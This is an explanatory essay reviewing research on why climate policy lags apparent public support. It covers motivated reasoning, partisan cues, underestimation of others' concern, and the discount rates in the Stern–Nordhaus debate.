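People who thought climate change had made their country's weather worse did support climate policies more. Cologna and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean only that supporters of climate policy are more likely to attribute bad weather to climate change. They also had only national data on exposure, so they could not tell which respondents had experienced a flood themselves.

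People can notice unusual weather without changing their minds about its cause. Among the 1,605 survey respondents in *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, those who had lived through more record-hot days were more likely to find 2022 unusually hot, but their belief in climate change was not significantly stronger. Gallup's respondents were more likely to attribute a warm winter to human activity (68 per cent) than a cold one (45 per cent). *Studying extreme events*, a review of recent research, concludes that disasters often reinforce opinions instead of changing them, so extreme weather may be slow to build public support for government action.

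### How much is left to explain

This evidence supports the view that the public never cared as much as the 80 per cent figure implies, and that governments have given voters roughly the climate policy they were willing to pay for. Some of the apparent support for climate policy isn't about the climate. Cologna and colleagues found that Africans were among the least likely to blame climate change for extreme weather, but among the most supportive of climate policies. When the Yale and George Mason researchers asked American voters for their most important reason to move to clean energy, only 13 per cent chose reducing global warming.

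The view that people already have the climate policy they want explains well why carbon taxes are scarce and why politicians can miss climate targets without losing office, but it does not explain inaction on measures that voters already support. In 2026, 77 per cent of American voters favoured regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant, and 73 per cent of adults wanted the country to take part in international climate efforts. During the same period, Kennedy and Pula note, the federal government weakened limits on power plants and withdrew from international climate agreements. Only a quarter of Americans expected the world to do enough, and 60 per cent thought the federal government was doing too little, which suggests that many did not have the policy they wanted.

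Shallow public awareness also cannot explain why most G20 governments, which know the science far better than their voters, are likely to miss targets they chose themselves. So the puzzle is smaller than the headline polls suggest, but two parts remain: governments neglect measures most people already want, and they break promises whose purpose they understand.

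## Motivated reasoning and party identity

Many people know what climate scientists think and disagree with them. *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather* (Bayes, Druckman and Molden, 2026) cites a survey in which 72 per cent of strong Republicans recognised that scientists think people are responsible for climate change, but only 36 per cent thought so themselves. So at least half of the strong Republicans who knew the scientists' conclusion did not share it.

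Psychologists often explain this as motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome rather than by its accuracy. A person who reasons this way may avoid articles likely to annoy them, rate an argument as stronger because they like its conclusion, or look for flaws only in studies they dislike. Someone who does none of this can still give a pollster the same answer, but different things would change their mind.

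| Explanation | Why the person doubts | What ought to change their mind |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | They have not come across the evidence | The evidence |
| Distrust of the source | They think scientists or journalists are unreliable | The same evidence from someone they trust |
| Taking cues | They adopt their party leaders' position to save effort | Leaders who change position |
| Motivated reasoning | They dislike what would follow if it were true | A change in what follows |

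### Why knowing more science might not help

The best-known argument that climate doubt is motivated comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*. One person's opinion has practically no effect on the climate, so a voter who is wrong about global warming will live through the same weather as if they had been right. But the opinion can have a large effect on their friendships and working life. Kahan and colleagues imagine an oil-refinery worker in Oklahoma City who admits to being anxious about the climate, and an English professor in Boston who tells her colleagues that the scientific consensus is a hoax. Coworkers might shun either of them, so each does better by believing what the people around them believe, even if it is wrong.

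Hardly anyone makes this calculation consciously. People accept evidence that fits their group's views and find fault with the rest without noticing, and those who are good with numbers and know some science can do both more skilfully. Psychologists call this identity-protective cognition. If it is common, the best-informed members of opposing groups should disagree the most. The collective result is much like overfishing, because each person gains by siding with the group, but together they fail to act on evidence that matters to all of them.

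Kahan and colleagues tested the prediction on a representative sample of 1,540 American adults. Participants rated the risk from climate change on a scale of 0 to 10, solved fourteen numerical problems, and answered questions about basic science (such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms) and their own values. People who favoured social hierarchy and disliked interference with individuals gave the risk an average rating of 3.15, compared with 7.4 among people who favoured equality and collective responsibility.

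People with higher scores were very slightly less concerned, with correlations of −0.05 for science knowledge and −0.09 for numeracy, where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 a perfect one. If ignorance were the problem, they would have been more concerned. Higher scores went with a little more concern among the egalitarians (0.08) and less concern among the hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the gap between the two groups was widest among the people best equipped to follow the science. The same pattern appeared for nuclear power.

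These correlations are tiny. A correlation of −0.12 accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers, whereas the two groups differed by more than four points out of ten. The study is good evidence that teaching more physics won't close the divide, but only modest evidence that skill widens it. Kahan and colleagues called their explanation provisional and asked for experiments to test it. They also did not measure how harshly people treat friends who depart from the group's opinion on climate, although their whole argument depends on this.

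Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for the same pattern in the General Social Survey, a large American poll. On stem-cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution, liberals and conservatives with more education disagreed more than those with less. On climate change, general education made no clear difference, but people who had taken science courses or did well on a science quiz were more politically divided. More education was not associated with a wider political gap on nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Americans argued about modified food but had not divided along party lines over it, so education seems to be associated with polarisation only on issues that already divide people politically.

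The climate result comes from interviews with only 141 people in 2010. Drummond and Fischhoff also noted that it can be explained without motivated reasoning. Educated people may be more confident than their knowledge justifies, or they may follow politics closely enough to know what their side thinks. The closest measure of climate knowledge in the data was a short quiz about the polar regions. Scores on it had no clear connection with polarisation, which fits the idea that political knowledge matters more.

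### Doubting the problem because of the remedy

A conservative might also doubt climate change because of what governments propose to do about it. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argued that people become more sceptical of a problem when they object to its best-known remedy. Troy Campbell explained in Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." Someone who dreads a carbon tax, for example, has a reason to hope that the planet isn't warming, even though the tax has no bearing on whether it is.

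In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read an IPCC statement about global warming and a proposed solution. According to VICE News, conservatives were more likely to say they believed the science when the proposal relied on new technology and free markets than when it relied on government regulation. Campbell and Kay found a similar effect on the left, where supporters of gun control were more sceptical about a crime problem when the proposed solution conflicted with their views on guns.

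Campbell told VICE News that the effect was about personal ideology and had nothing to do with belonging to a group, which makes it different from identity protection. Kahan's refinery worker doubts climate change because of his colleagues, while Campbell's conservative would doubt it even without a group, as long as he still disliked regulation.

The theory also appeals to campaigners, because it suggests they could win conservatives over by proposing different policies. In *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (Bangor Daily News, 2014), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the parties will agree on the science only if reformers can show that cutting emissions is compatible with free markets and strong growth.

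Messages designed along these lines have done poorly in later tests. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) ran five replications of three highly cited messaging strategies, with 3,216 participants, and found only limited evidence that the messages persuaded anyone. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six strategies changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. The messages worked about equally well on Republicans and Democrats, but a message that removes a specifically conservative objection should work much better on conservatives.

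Appeals to conservative moral values have not done better. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a database of replications, records a failed 2026 attempt to repeat a well-known experiment on such appeals. In that attempt, the appeals did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives. In an earlier experiment described by Bayes and colleagues, Republicans each read one of eight messages in favour of government action, some from a former Republican congressman. None raised support and three lowered it, although Bayes and colleagues add that such backlash is uncommon and that people usually just dismiss what they don't want to hear.

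Solution aversion may still partly explain why conservatives came to doubt climate science. For decades they have heard warnings about warming and calls for regulation from the same people, and a paragraph about green technology may be too little to break that association. But the recent results suggest that rewording the message would not help much.

### Could doubters be trying to get it right?

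In a 2019 review, *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued that most of the evidence for motivated reasoning is equally consistent with people wanting to be accurate but disagreeing about which sources are credible.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how this could happen. A person multiplies the odds they gave a claim beforehand by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

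Suppose Ana and Ben each think there is a 50 per cent chance that warming is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 1. A government institute then publishes an alarming report. Ana trusts the institute. She thinks it had an 80 per cent chance of publishing such a report if the danger is real and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't. That makes the report four times as likely if the danger is real, so her odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Ben thinks the institute publishes alarming reports when its evidence is weak and it needs money. He puts the chances at 40 per cent if the danger is real and 60 per cent if it isn't. That makes the report only two-thirds as likely if the danger is real, so his odds fall to 2 to 3, or 40 per cent. After reading the same report they are 40 points apart, although neither wanted a particular answer or got the arithmetic wrong.

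Ben has to be very suspicious to treat a warning as a sign of safety. With ordinary distrust, he would expect an alarming report whatever the truth was, so he would stay at 50 per cent while Ana's estimate moved away from his.

Honest reasoning can produce distrust as well as start from it. Carl thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that warming is dangerous. He considers it equally likely that the institute warns only of real dangers and that it always warns. After the report warns of danger, he raises the chance to 18 per cent, but his confidence that the institute is reliable falls from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. A second warning won't change either estimate, because he now fully expects one.

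This makes some apparent evidence of motivated reasoning hard to interpret. *Climate Change and the Covid-19 Pandemic* reports an experiment, part of a large 2022 German survey, that tested for motivated reasoning. People found news articles more credible when the articles confirmed what they already believed, but Carl would have given the same answers. The tendency was weaker for climate change than for Covid-19.

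Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook tried to separate the two explanations in *Reasoning about climate change* (2023). They asked people to judge arguments for and against human-caused warming, and rushed or distracted some of them to make careful thought harder. If people reason to defend their party, those with more opportunity to reason should be more partisan. Instead, the judgements of people with more opportunity fitted their own earlier beliefs more closely, and once the researchers accounted for those beliefs, reasoning did not make party matter more. That counts against Kahan's explanation of why skilled people disagree, but it doesn't show where the earlier beliefs came from. If Ben distrusts the institute only because his party does, his reasoning may have been motivated earlier.

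Researchers can't randomly assign people to a party, but they can randomly give some people a selfish reason to doubt climate science. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) tested this approach on 4,000 American adults in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, which a journal accepted before they collected the data. Some participants could take $20 from a climate charity and keep it, while others could only choose which of two climate charities received the money. Participants then guessed how many climate scientists out of 100 doubt that human activity is the main cause of warming, and could earn up to $4 for accuracy. Those who had taken the charity's money would presumably feel better believing that many scientists had doubts.

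About 41 per cent of those who could take the money did so. But people who could take it guessed that 33 scientists in 100 were doubtful, compared with a guess of 36 among people who could not. This small difference was the opposite of what Stoetzer and Zimmermann expected, and could easily be due to chance. In another part of the experiment, participants chose between an accurate video and one that played down climate change. About half chose the slanted video, whether or not they had been able to take the money. People who knew they could watch the slanted video afterwards were not significantly more likely to take the money.

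These experiments do not support the popular idea that people deny climate change to excuse their own driving and flying. But participants had little to feel guilty about compared with someone who has made a career in coal. Only one participant in ten received a payout, and in the guessing experiment it depended on only one of that person's two decisions, so choosing the $20 was worth $1 on average.

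Stoetzer and Zimmermann also tested self-interest rather than group loyalty, but among people who could not take the money, 60 per cent of Republicans chose the slanted video, compared with 39 per cent of Democrats. University of Bonn (2024) suggests that some people may partly define themselves by their disbelief in climate change. Alternatively, Stoetzer and Zimmermann suggest that Americans may consider harming the climate acceptable enough not to need an excuse.

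### What party leaders contribute

People may judge a policy by which party endorses it. In an experiment that Bayes and colleagues describe, Americans read about an energy law passed in 2007. They supported it when told that their own party endorsed it and opposed it when told that the other party did. Some may have followed their party to avoid the effort of examining the evidence, but others were probably looking for objections, because participants spent longer on the information when the endorsement came from the other party.

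The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied how American news organisations covered climate change as the public became polarised. They found that politicians were more prominent in the coverage than organised sceptics, and that Democrats calling for action were especially prominent. They concluded that many Republicans became sceptical in reaction to Democratic politicians. Industry-funded doubt could still have influenced voters through the politicians they follow.

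Partisan doubt can also appear quickly and affect what people do. Bayes and colleagues cite a study that used smartphone locations to track evacuations in Florida before a hurricane in 2017. Residents of Republican-leaning precincts were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to follow the evacuation advice than residents of Democratic-leaning ones. Researchers found no such gap for earlier hurricanes. This fits poorly with the identity-protection argument, which depends on mistaken beliefs being harmless to the individual, since staying at home in a hurricane can be fatal. Distrust of officials and cues from political figures explain the gap better.

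If leaders matter this much, public opinion should depend on what a country's parties say, and there is some evidence that it does. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, campaigned for a limit on emissions with tradable permits. In Britain the same year, only a handful of MPs voted against the Climate Change Act, which set legally binding targets. In 2025 the Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch promised to repeal the Act, although the scientific case had not weakened since 2008.

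### Doubt and delay outside the United States

Matthew Hornsey and colleagues combined 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 countries in a 2016 review. Political views and values predicted belief in climate change better than education, sex or experience of extreme weather. But belief had only a small to moderate effect on people's willingness to act, so even persuading every sceptic might change behaviour less than campaigners hope.

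Most research on ideology and climate scepticism came from the United States, so in 2018 Hornsey, Emily Harris and Kelly Fielding compared it with 24 other countries. Conservatives were also more sceptical in some of those countries, but the relationship was weak in most of them and was stronger and more consistent in the United States. Conservatism evidently does not require people to reject climate science. Bayes and colleagues describe a much sharper divide worldwide. The pattern may well be international, but its strength varies too much between countries to generalise from the United States.

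A later analysis of Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues' eleven-intervention experiment also found that, across 60 countries, conservatives believed in climate change less and supported climate policy less than liberals, but did about as much of a tedious task that funded tree planting. Politics may be more closely tied to what people say about the climate than to what they are prepared to do about it.

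Polarisation explains a good deal about American climate policy. Donald Trump, a Republican, withdrew the country from the Paris Agreement in both of his terms as president, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, rejoined it in between. Polarisation may also explain some of the difference between countries, since Britain has cut its emissions to roughly half their 1990 level, mostly while its main parties agreed on the goal. But the shortfall in action is too widespread for polarisation to be the main cause, since emissions have risen in most countries over the past decade. China's government accepts the science and faces no rival party that denies it, yet China emits more than any other country.

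American politicians were reluctant to act even before their voters became so divided. In July 1997, when Republicans and Democrats disagreed much less about the climate than they do now, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty like the one governments were about to negotiate in Kyoto. The senators objected that such a treaty would limit American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries, and that it might harm the American economy.

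## Underestimating how many others care

People who accept the science may still hold back because they think hardly anyone else would join in. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people hold a view but believe that most others do not. Suppose eight of ten people in an office are willing to stop flying to meetings, but each of the eight thinks only two or three colleagues agree. Nobody raises the idea, and each of them takes the silence as proof that the others prefer to fly.

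False consensus is a different error. *Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public* (2026), an Irish study, defines it as overestimating how common one's own view is. This error would lead the two keen flyers to guess too low and the other eight to guess too high, whereas under pluralistic ignorance even the eight guess too low.

People may also hide their views, or profess opinions they don't hold, because they are afraid of losing friends, reputation or money, as Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite explain in *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies* (2026). Some of them may already know how many others agree with them, so they would learn nothing new from a poll. But their silence misleads everyone else, so even a few fearful people can cause widespread pluralistic ignorance.

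### The size of the gap

The broadest evidence that people make this mistake about the climate comes from four economists, Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk. They used the Gallup World Poll of 2021 and 2022 to question 129,902 people in 125 countries, which produce 96 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases. Interviewers asked people whether they would be "willing to contribute 1% of [their] household income every month to ...". They also asked each person to estimate how many of 100 others in the same country would be willing to contribute at least that much.

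Worldwide, 69 per cent of people said they would pay the proposed share of their income to fight climate change, and another 6 per cent would pay a smaller share. On average, people guessed that 43 per cent of their fellow citizens would pay the proposed share. The average guess was too low in every country, although in one the difference could have been chance. Almost three-quarters of people guessed more than 10 points too low. *Why global support for climate action is 'systematically underestimated'* (Evans, 2024) quotes the economists as saying that a majority was willing to pay in 114 countries, but that in 110 countries most people thought fewer than half of their fellow citizens would be.

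In the typical country where Gallup interviewed by telephone, about 9 per cent of the people it tried to reach took part. People who agree to an unpaid half-hour interview may also be more willing than average to pay for a common good. If so, the true share who are willing is below 69 per cent, and people underestimate it by less than it appears.

Americans also underestimate support for particular climate policies. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) compared 6,119 Americans' estimates of support with polls that had described the policies in the same words. A carbon tax that paid for cuts in other taxes had the support of 67 per cent, but the average guess was 37 per cent. Wind and solar power on public land had the support of 80 per cent, and the average guess was 43 per cent. Republicans guessed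 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats, as false consensus would predict, but Democrats also put support for every policy below half. The average error was almost the same for people with doctorates (27 points) as for people who had left school without a diploma (28 points).

The news may be partly to blame. People who watched Fox News or followed other conservative outlets underestimated support by more, though Sparkman and colleagues found that the audience of every kind of outlet underestimated it by roughly 25 to 30 points. The four economists told Evans that journalists used to give a small number of sceptics a lot of attention, and that people may take slow progress on climate change as a sign that others don't care. If they do, inaction is a cause of the misjudgement and may also result from it.

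Politicians' advisers make the same mistake, and theirs could matter more. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed congressional staff for a 2019 study. According to Sparkman and colleagues' summary, many of the staff underestimated support for limits on carbon pollution in their own districts. People attending the UN Environment Assembly also underestimated global support for climate action, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Policymakers underestimate public support for climate action, Oxford research finds*. They did so about as much as the general public, despite knowing more about the climate.

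### How a wrong guess could hold people back

Many people are what economists call conditional cooperators, who contribute to a common good if they expect others to. In the 125-country survey, each extra percentage point in a person's guess of how many others were willing to pay was associated with a 0.46-point higher chance that they were willing to pay too. If higher guesses made people more willing, correcting the 26-point error would raise the share willing to pay by 12 points, to 81 per cent. But false consensus would produce the same correlation, because people who would pay tend to assume that others would too.

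When people underestimate how many others care, the harm depends on how many others each person needs to see taking part before joining in. Imagine a town of 100 people who decide each year whether to pay into a fund for cutting emissions.

| Number of residents | When they pay |
|---|---|
| 10 | Always |
| 20 | If they expect at least 30 people to pay |
| 40 | If they expect at least 50 people to pay |
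| 30 | Never |

If everyone expects 70 people to pay, the first three groups pay, which makes 70, as expected. If everyone expects 43, the group of 40 doesn't pay and only 30 people do. The next year everyone expects 30, and the same 30 pay again. The residents are no less generous in the second case, but the fund gets less than half as much money, and the low expectations seem to have been right.

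Small changes to the example remove the problem or make it harder to solve. If the group of 40 needed to expect only 40 people to pay, the guess of 43 would be high enough and the error would do no harm. If they based their decision on how many people had paid, rather than how many said they would, a poll showing 70 willing residents would not persuade them while only 30 were paying.

Learning that others agree might also work in ways unrelated to thresholds. Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs* that it could make people comfortable saying what they already think. It could also change a doubter's mind, since the fact that most people believe climate scientists is some reason to think the scientists are right.

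### Telling people the truth

In *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (2024), Andre, Boneva and colleagues tested whether correcting people's guesses about how many others care changes what they do. They told some of 6,000 American adults that 62 per cent of Americans say they try to fight global warming, and told others that 79 per cent think people should try. A control group got neither figure. Participants had guessed about 10 points too low on the first figure and 17 on the second. Each then divided $450 between themselves and a charity that offsets carbon dioxide emissions, and the researchers carried out the decisions of 25 people picked at random.

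Seeing the first figure raised donations by $12, or about 5 per cent, and seeing the second raised them by $16, or about 6 per cent. Support for climate policies rose by 0.09 and 0.07 standard deviations, well below what is usually considered a small effect. Participants did not become clearly more willing to protest, volunteer or contact officials. Because so few of the choices were paid out, giving an extra $12 cost the average participant only a few cents.

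Learning how many Americans try to fight climate change raised donations by $39 among people who doubted that humans cause it. It made no significant difference among people who accepted the human cause, although most of them could have given more. Neither this figure nor the 79 per cent figure raised policy support much among people who already believed in climate change. Andre and colleagues suggest that the sceptics may have been surprised to find themselves in a minority. This comparison was exploratory, and the contrast was weaker for the 79 per cent figure. Still, pluralistic ignorance is supposed to hold back people who already care, and the information seems to have worked more by persuading doubters than by prompting those people to act.

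Later experiments have mostly been less encouraging. *What we think others think and do about climate change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) found that correcting people's beliefs about others was largely ineffective across 11 countries. The one exception was a slight increase in people's willingness to voice their opinion, but the effect size was 0.05, and the true effect could easily be zero.

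Barnfield and colleagues showed half of a sample of 2,801 Germans a page of real poll results shortly before the 2021 election. In a second survey two weeks later, this group's estimates of public support for several policies were still 2 to 3 points higher than the control group's. Among people whose initial guesses were lowest, the difference was as much as 8 points. But the polls did not change people's own beliefs, their support for the policies, or their plans to fly less or switch to renewable electricity. Readers briefly thought parliament was more likely to pass climate laws, but that effect had disappeared by the second survey.

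Germany may be a poor place to look for a large effect, because Germans' guesses were already fairly close. On four of the five survey statements, the typical respondent overestimated how many people agreed.

Galdikiene and colleagues ran their experiment with 1,587 US Democrats and Republicans. Participants guessed how many voters supported a carbon tax, and some then learned the true figure. Each participant could keep $10 or give any part of it to a group lobbying for such a tax. Those who had guessed too low gave no more after learning the true figure, while those who had guessed too high gave less. People who overestimate support may include some of the keenest campaigners, so publicising accurate figures risks discouraging them.

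The same participants did become more willing to talk after learning the true figure. They accepted a smaller payment to join a video discussion of climate policy with someone from their own party. Madalina Vlasceanu, who led the eleven-intervention experiment, told Milligan (2026, *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*) that behaviour other people can see, such as protesting or not eating meat, might encourage them more than private donations do.

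Milligan was reporting on five experiments that Kevin Tiede, Katharina Maur and Cornelia Betsch ran in Germany and the United States, with 5,081 participants in all. In the last two, the researchers told some people that 68 per cent of participants had said they would give 1 per cent of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, and told others that only 4 per cent had actually given it. The first group said they were more willing to give, but neither group's donations differed clearly from those of people who were told neither figure.

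These results make it unlikely that correcting the error would have a large effect, at least if the correction is a single message on a screen. They don't prove that the American study was wrong, because an experiment with 1,587 people could easily miss a 5 per cent rise in donations.

### Are people really too pessimistic?

Tiede and his colleagues also doubt that people are especially pessimistic about each other. Their participants thought 23 per cent of people had donated to WWF, almost six times the true share. The University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published* explains that people tend to guess too close to the middle when they estimate proportions, so they underestimate large majorities and overestimate small minorities. The other surveys show a similar pattern.

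| What people estimated | Source | True share | Typical guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans who support wind and solar on public land | Sparkman and colleagues | 80% | 43% |
| Americans who think people should try to fight warming | Andre and colleagues | 79% | 61% |
| People willing to pay 1% of income | 125-country survey | 69% | 43% |
| Germans who want to ban sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2030 | Barnfield and colleagues | 28% | 33% |
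| Participants who gave 1% of income to WWF | Milligan | 4% | 23% |

A rough calculation suggests that this habit could account for much of the gap. In the survey where 4 per cent donated, 37 per cent had said they would, and the average guess for that figure was 34 per cent. A straight line through those two results predicts an average guess of about 45 per cent when the true share is 69 per cent, as it was in the 125-country survey. The average guess there was 43 per cent. A line through two points is weak evidence, but it suggests that pessimism specific to climate need not explain much of the gap.

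Some results don't fit, however. The same line predicts a guess of 44 per cent for the American carbon tax, well above the 37 per cent that people gave. Andre and colleagues also paid people for accurate guesses about how much of the $450 others had donated. The true average was $225, exactly half, so a pull towards the middle can't explain why the average guess was only $128. In *Society might be greener than you think*, participants also underestimated how much others gave to offset emissions when real money was involved. Some of the underestimation therefore probably reflects genuine pessimism.

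A wrong guess that comes from a general difficulty with percentages may have less influence on behaviour. Someone who tells an interviewer "43" may never have thought about the question before. If so, the guess hadn't been holding them back, which may be why correcting it so often makes no difference to what people do.

People can also easily tell a pollster they would give and then not do it. In the WWF experiment, at most about one in nine of the people who said they would donate did so, and that assumes every donor had promised to give. Survey answers are still somewhat informative, since Americans who told Andre's team that they would pay 1 per cent of their income gave 43 per cent more to a climate charity in an experiment. But respondents who doubted that most people would pay may have been thinking about what others do rather than what they say. If so, the WWF experiment suggests that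 even these respondents overestimated how many people would pay, and a conditional cooperator who knew all the facts might contribute less.

Giving money to one charity on the spot is a harsh test, though. Tiede told Milligan that promises and donations are only partly comparable, and that people might give more if they had longer to decide and could choose the cause. People who refuse to pay alone may still support a tax that everyone has to pay, which would cut emissions far more.

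### How much delay this could explain

Ordinary people underestimate how many others care, but this probably explains only a small part of the delay. Even if the correlation in the 125-country survey were entirely causal, correcting the error would add only 12 percentage points to a share that is already a large majority. In the most favourable experiment, correcting it raised donations by 6 per cent. Voters also don't need to know what their neighbours think before they choose a candidate, because the ballot is secret.

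The error could matter more among people who decide on behalf of others. An adviser who thinks voters oppose limits on power plants may tell a member of Congress to avoid the subject, and the limits may never come to a vote. None of the experiments described here corrected the guesses of politicians or their staff, so it is hard to say how often this happens. Such misjudgments might help explain why popular measures stall, although a politician who read the polls correctly would also see that most voters don't choose candidates based on climate policy.

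## Discounting future harm

People who accept the science, and know their neighbours do too, still have to decide how much to pay now to prevent damage that mostly comes later. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted this year can warm the planet for centuries, while the cost of avoiding it falls on this year's budget. Economists weigh the two using a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they reduce a future cost or benefit to express it in today's money. Critics often blame high discount rates for slow climate policy. Ordinary voters may also be impatient, and few politicians stay in office long enough to get credit for preventing a flood in 2070. These explanations need separate evidence, because economists could choose the wrong rate even if voters were perfectly patient.

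### The Ramsey rule

Most arguments about the discount rate start from a rule that the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out in 1928. It gives two reasons to value a future dollar less than a present one.

Economists discount future harm for two reasons. One is pure time preference (δ), which is how much less a person's wellbeing counts for each year it lies in the future. The other is that future people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do them less good. How much less depends on how fast consumption per person grows (g) and how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer (η). To someone twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth half as much if η is 1 and a quarter as much if η is 2. Economists also treat η as a measure of aversion to inequality, because a higher value gives a stronger reason to move money from rich to poor.

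Over one year, consumption grows by g per cent, so the value of an extra dollar falls by about η times g per cent. Pure time preference takes off another δ per cent. The discount rate r is the sum of the two:

r = δ + ηg

A dollar of damage t years from now is then worth 1/(1 + r)^t dollars today.

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the British government that called for deep cuts in emissions to begin almost at once. Most economists who had modelled the problem favoured a slower start. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, traced most of the difference to the discount rate. He thought most economists would accept a value of 2 for each of the rate's three inputs. Nordhaus's model of the time used a lower value for one of them, pure time preference, but its discount rate was still about four times Stern's.

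| | δ | η | g | Discount rate | Value today of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |
| Weitzman's guess at the usual view | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | $2.9 billion |

Even if Stern and Nordhaus had agreed on every physical effect of warming, their discount rates would have led them to differ more than fiftyfold on what it was worth paying to prevent damage a century away. Nordhaus's discount rate falls over time as growth slows. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, put his long-run rate at 4.5 per cent, which would make about $1 trillion of damage a century away worth $12 billion today.

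Stern and Nordhaus disagree only partly about how much future generations matter, although people often describe their dispute that way. Pure time preference accounts for 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between their discount rates. The rest comes from how rich they expect future people to be and how much less they think a rich person needs the money.

Weitzman illustrated the consequences with the example of giving up 1 per cent of the world's income now to avoid losing 5 per cent a century from now. With Stern's inputs, the benefit is 4.5 times the cost. With a discount rate of 6 per cent and growth of 2 per cent, it is about a tenth of the cost.

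### Ethics or market returns

Stern set δ at only 0.1 per cent on moral grounds. He thought that a person's date of birth should not affect how much their suffering counts, and kept δ above zero only to allow for the chance that humanity doesn't survive. Ramsey held much the same view. Weitzman called it a paternalistic minority position, because people show in their everyday saving and investing that they prefer the present.

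Nordhaus starts from what investments earn. If they earn 5.5 per cent a year, $4.7 billion grows to $1 trillion in a century, so a government that spends $50 billion now to prevent $1 trillion of damage in 2126 has made a poor investment. It could have left people in 2126 far richer by investing the money elsewhere. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, therefore set δ and η so that the model's discount rate matches market returns. They add that in doing so they are not judging the resulting distribution of income to be just.

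The investment argument is strong if somebody makes the alternative investment and the victims of warming receive the proceeds. But governments that decline to spend on climate policy do not usually invest the money for people whose homes will flood. It is also odd to use a rate that describes how people behave to calculate what governments ought to do.

A high η has awkward consequences too. It justifies doing less for our descendants because they will be rich, but by the same logic rich countries should give far more to poor ones today, which hardly any government does. The rule also uses average growth, so it would understate the loss to a farmer in a poor country whose harvest fails in 2100 and who is no better off than people are now.

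### Uncertainty and catastrophe

Weitzman rejected the inputs Stern used but thought Stern's conclusion might still be right. He argued that economists were much less sure of the correct discount rate than they admitted.

That uncertainty gives the low rate more influence than a simple average of the rates would. Suppose an economist thinks the right rate is equally likely to be 1.4 or 5.5 per cent. Damage of $1 trillion in a century has a present value of $249 billion at the low rate and $4.7 billion at the high rate, so its expected present value is $127 billion. That is equivalent to using a rate of 2.1 per cent, whereas the average of the two rates, 3.45 per cent, would give only $34 billion. Over long periods the high rate reduces the present value to almost nothing, so nearly all the expected value comes from the chance that the low rate is correct. Drupp and colleagues note that this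 method is difficult to apply to disagreements among experts, because the right way to weight their answers depends on whether they disagree about facts, such as future growth, or about values.

Weitzman's main argument was about catastrophe. The Ramsey rule makes future damage look small because it assumes that people will be richer, but severe warming could make them poorer. If consumption shrank by 1 per cent a year for a century, Nordhaus's own δ and η would give a discount rate of minus 0.5 per cent, and $1 trillion of damage at the end of that century would be worth $1.65 trillion today. Weitzman thought that the probability distribution had a thick tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are more likely than a bell curve would suggest. If so, most of the benefit of cutting emissions comes from avoiding a few terrible outcomes, and the spending is best thought of as insurance.

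Nobody knows how likely those futures are, so we can't use the argument to decide how much insurance to buy. Standard models barely represent them. In DICE, the model that Barrage and Nordhaus use, 3°C of warming causes damage equal to 3.1 per cent of output. The same formula gives only 12.5 per cent for 6°C, and they warn readers not to rely on it above about 4°C.

### What the experts recommend

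To find out how representative Stern and Nordhaus were, Drupp and colleagues wrote to 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals, and 185 gave figures. The median recommendation for long-term public projects was 2 per cent, at which $1 trillion a century from now is worth $138 billion today. Answers ranged from 0 to 10 per cent, but 77 per cent of the experts found 2 per cent acceptable and 92 per cent could accept a rate somewhere between 1 and 3 per cent. Thirty per cent recommended Stern's 1.4 per cent or lower, and 9 per cent recommended 4.5 per cent or higher.

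Drupp and colleagues used the Ramsey rule to calculate the discount rate that each expert's own inputs implied. Only 36 experts recommended that rate, and most recommended a lower one. In their comments, some mentioned uncertainty about growth, and others expected nature to become scarcer and so more valuable.

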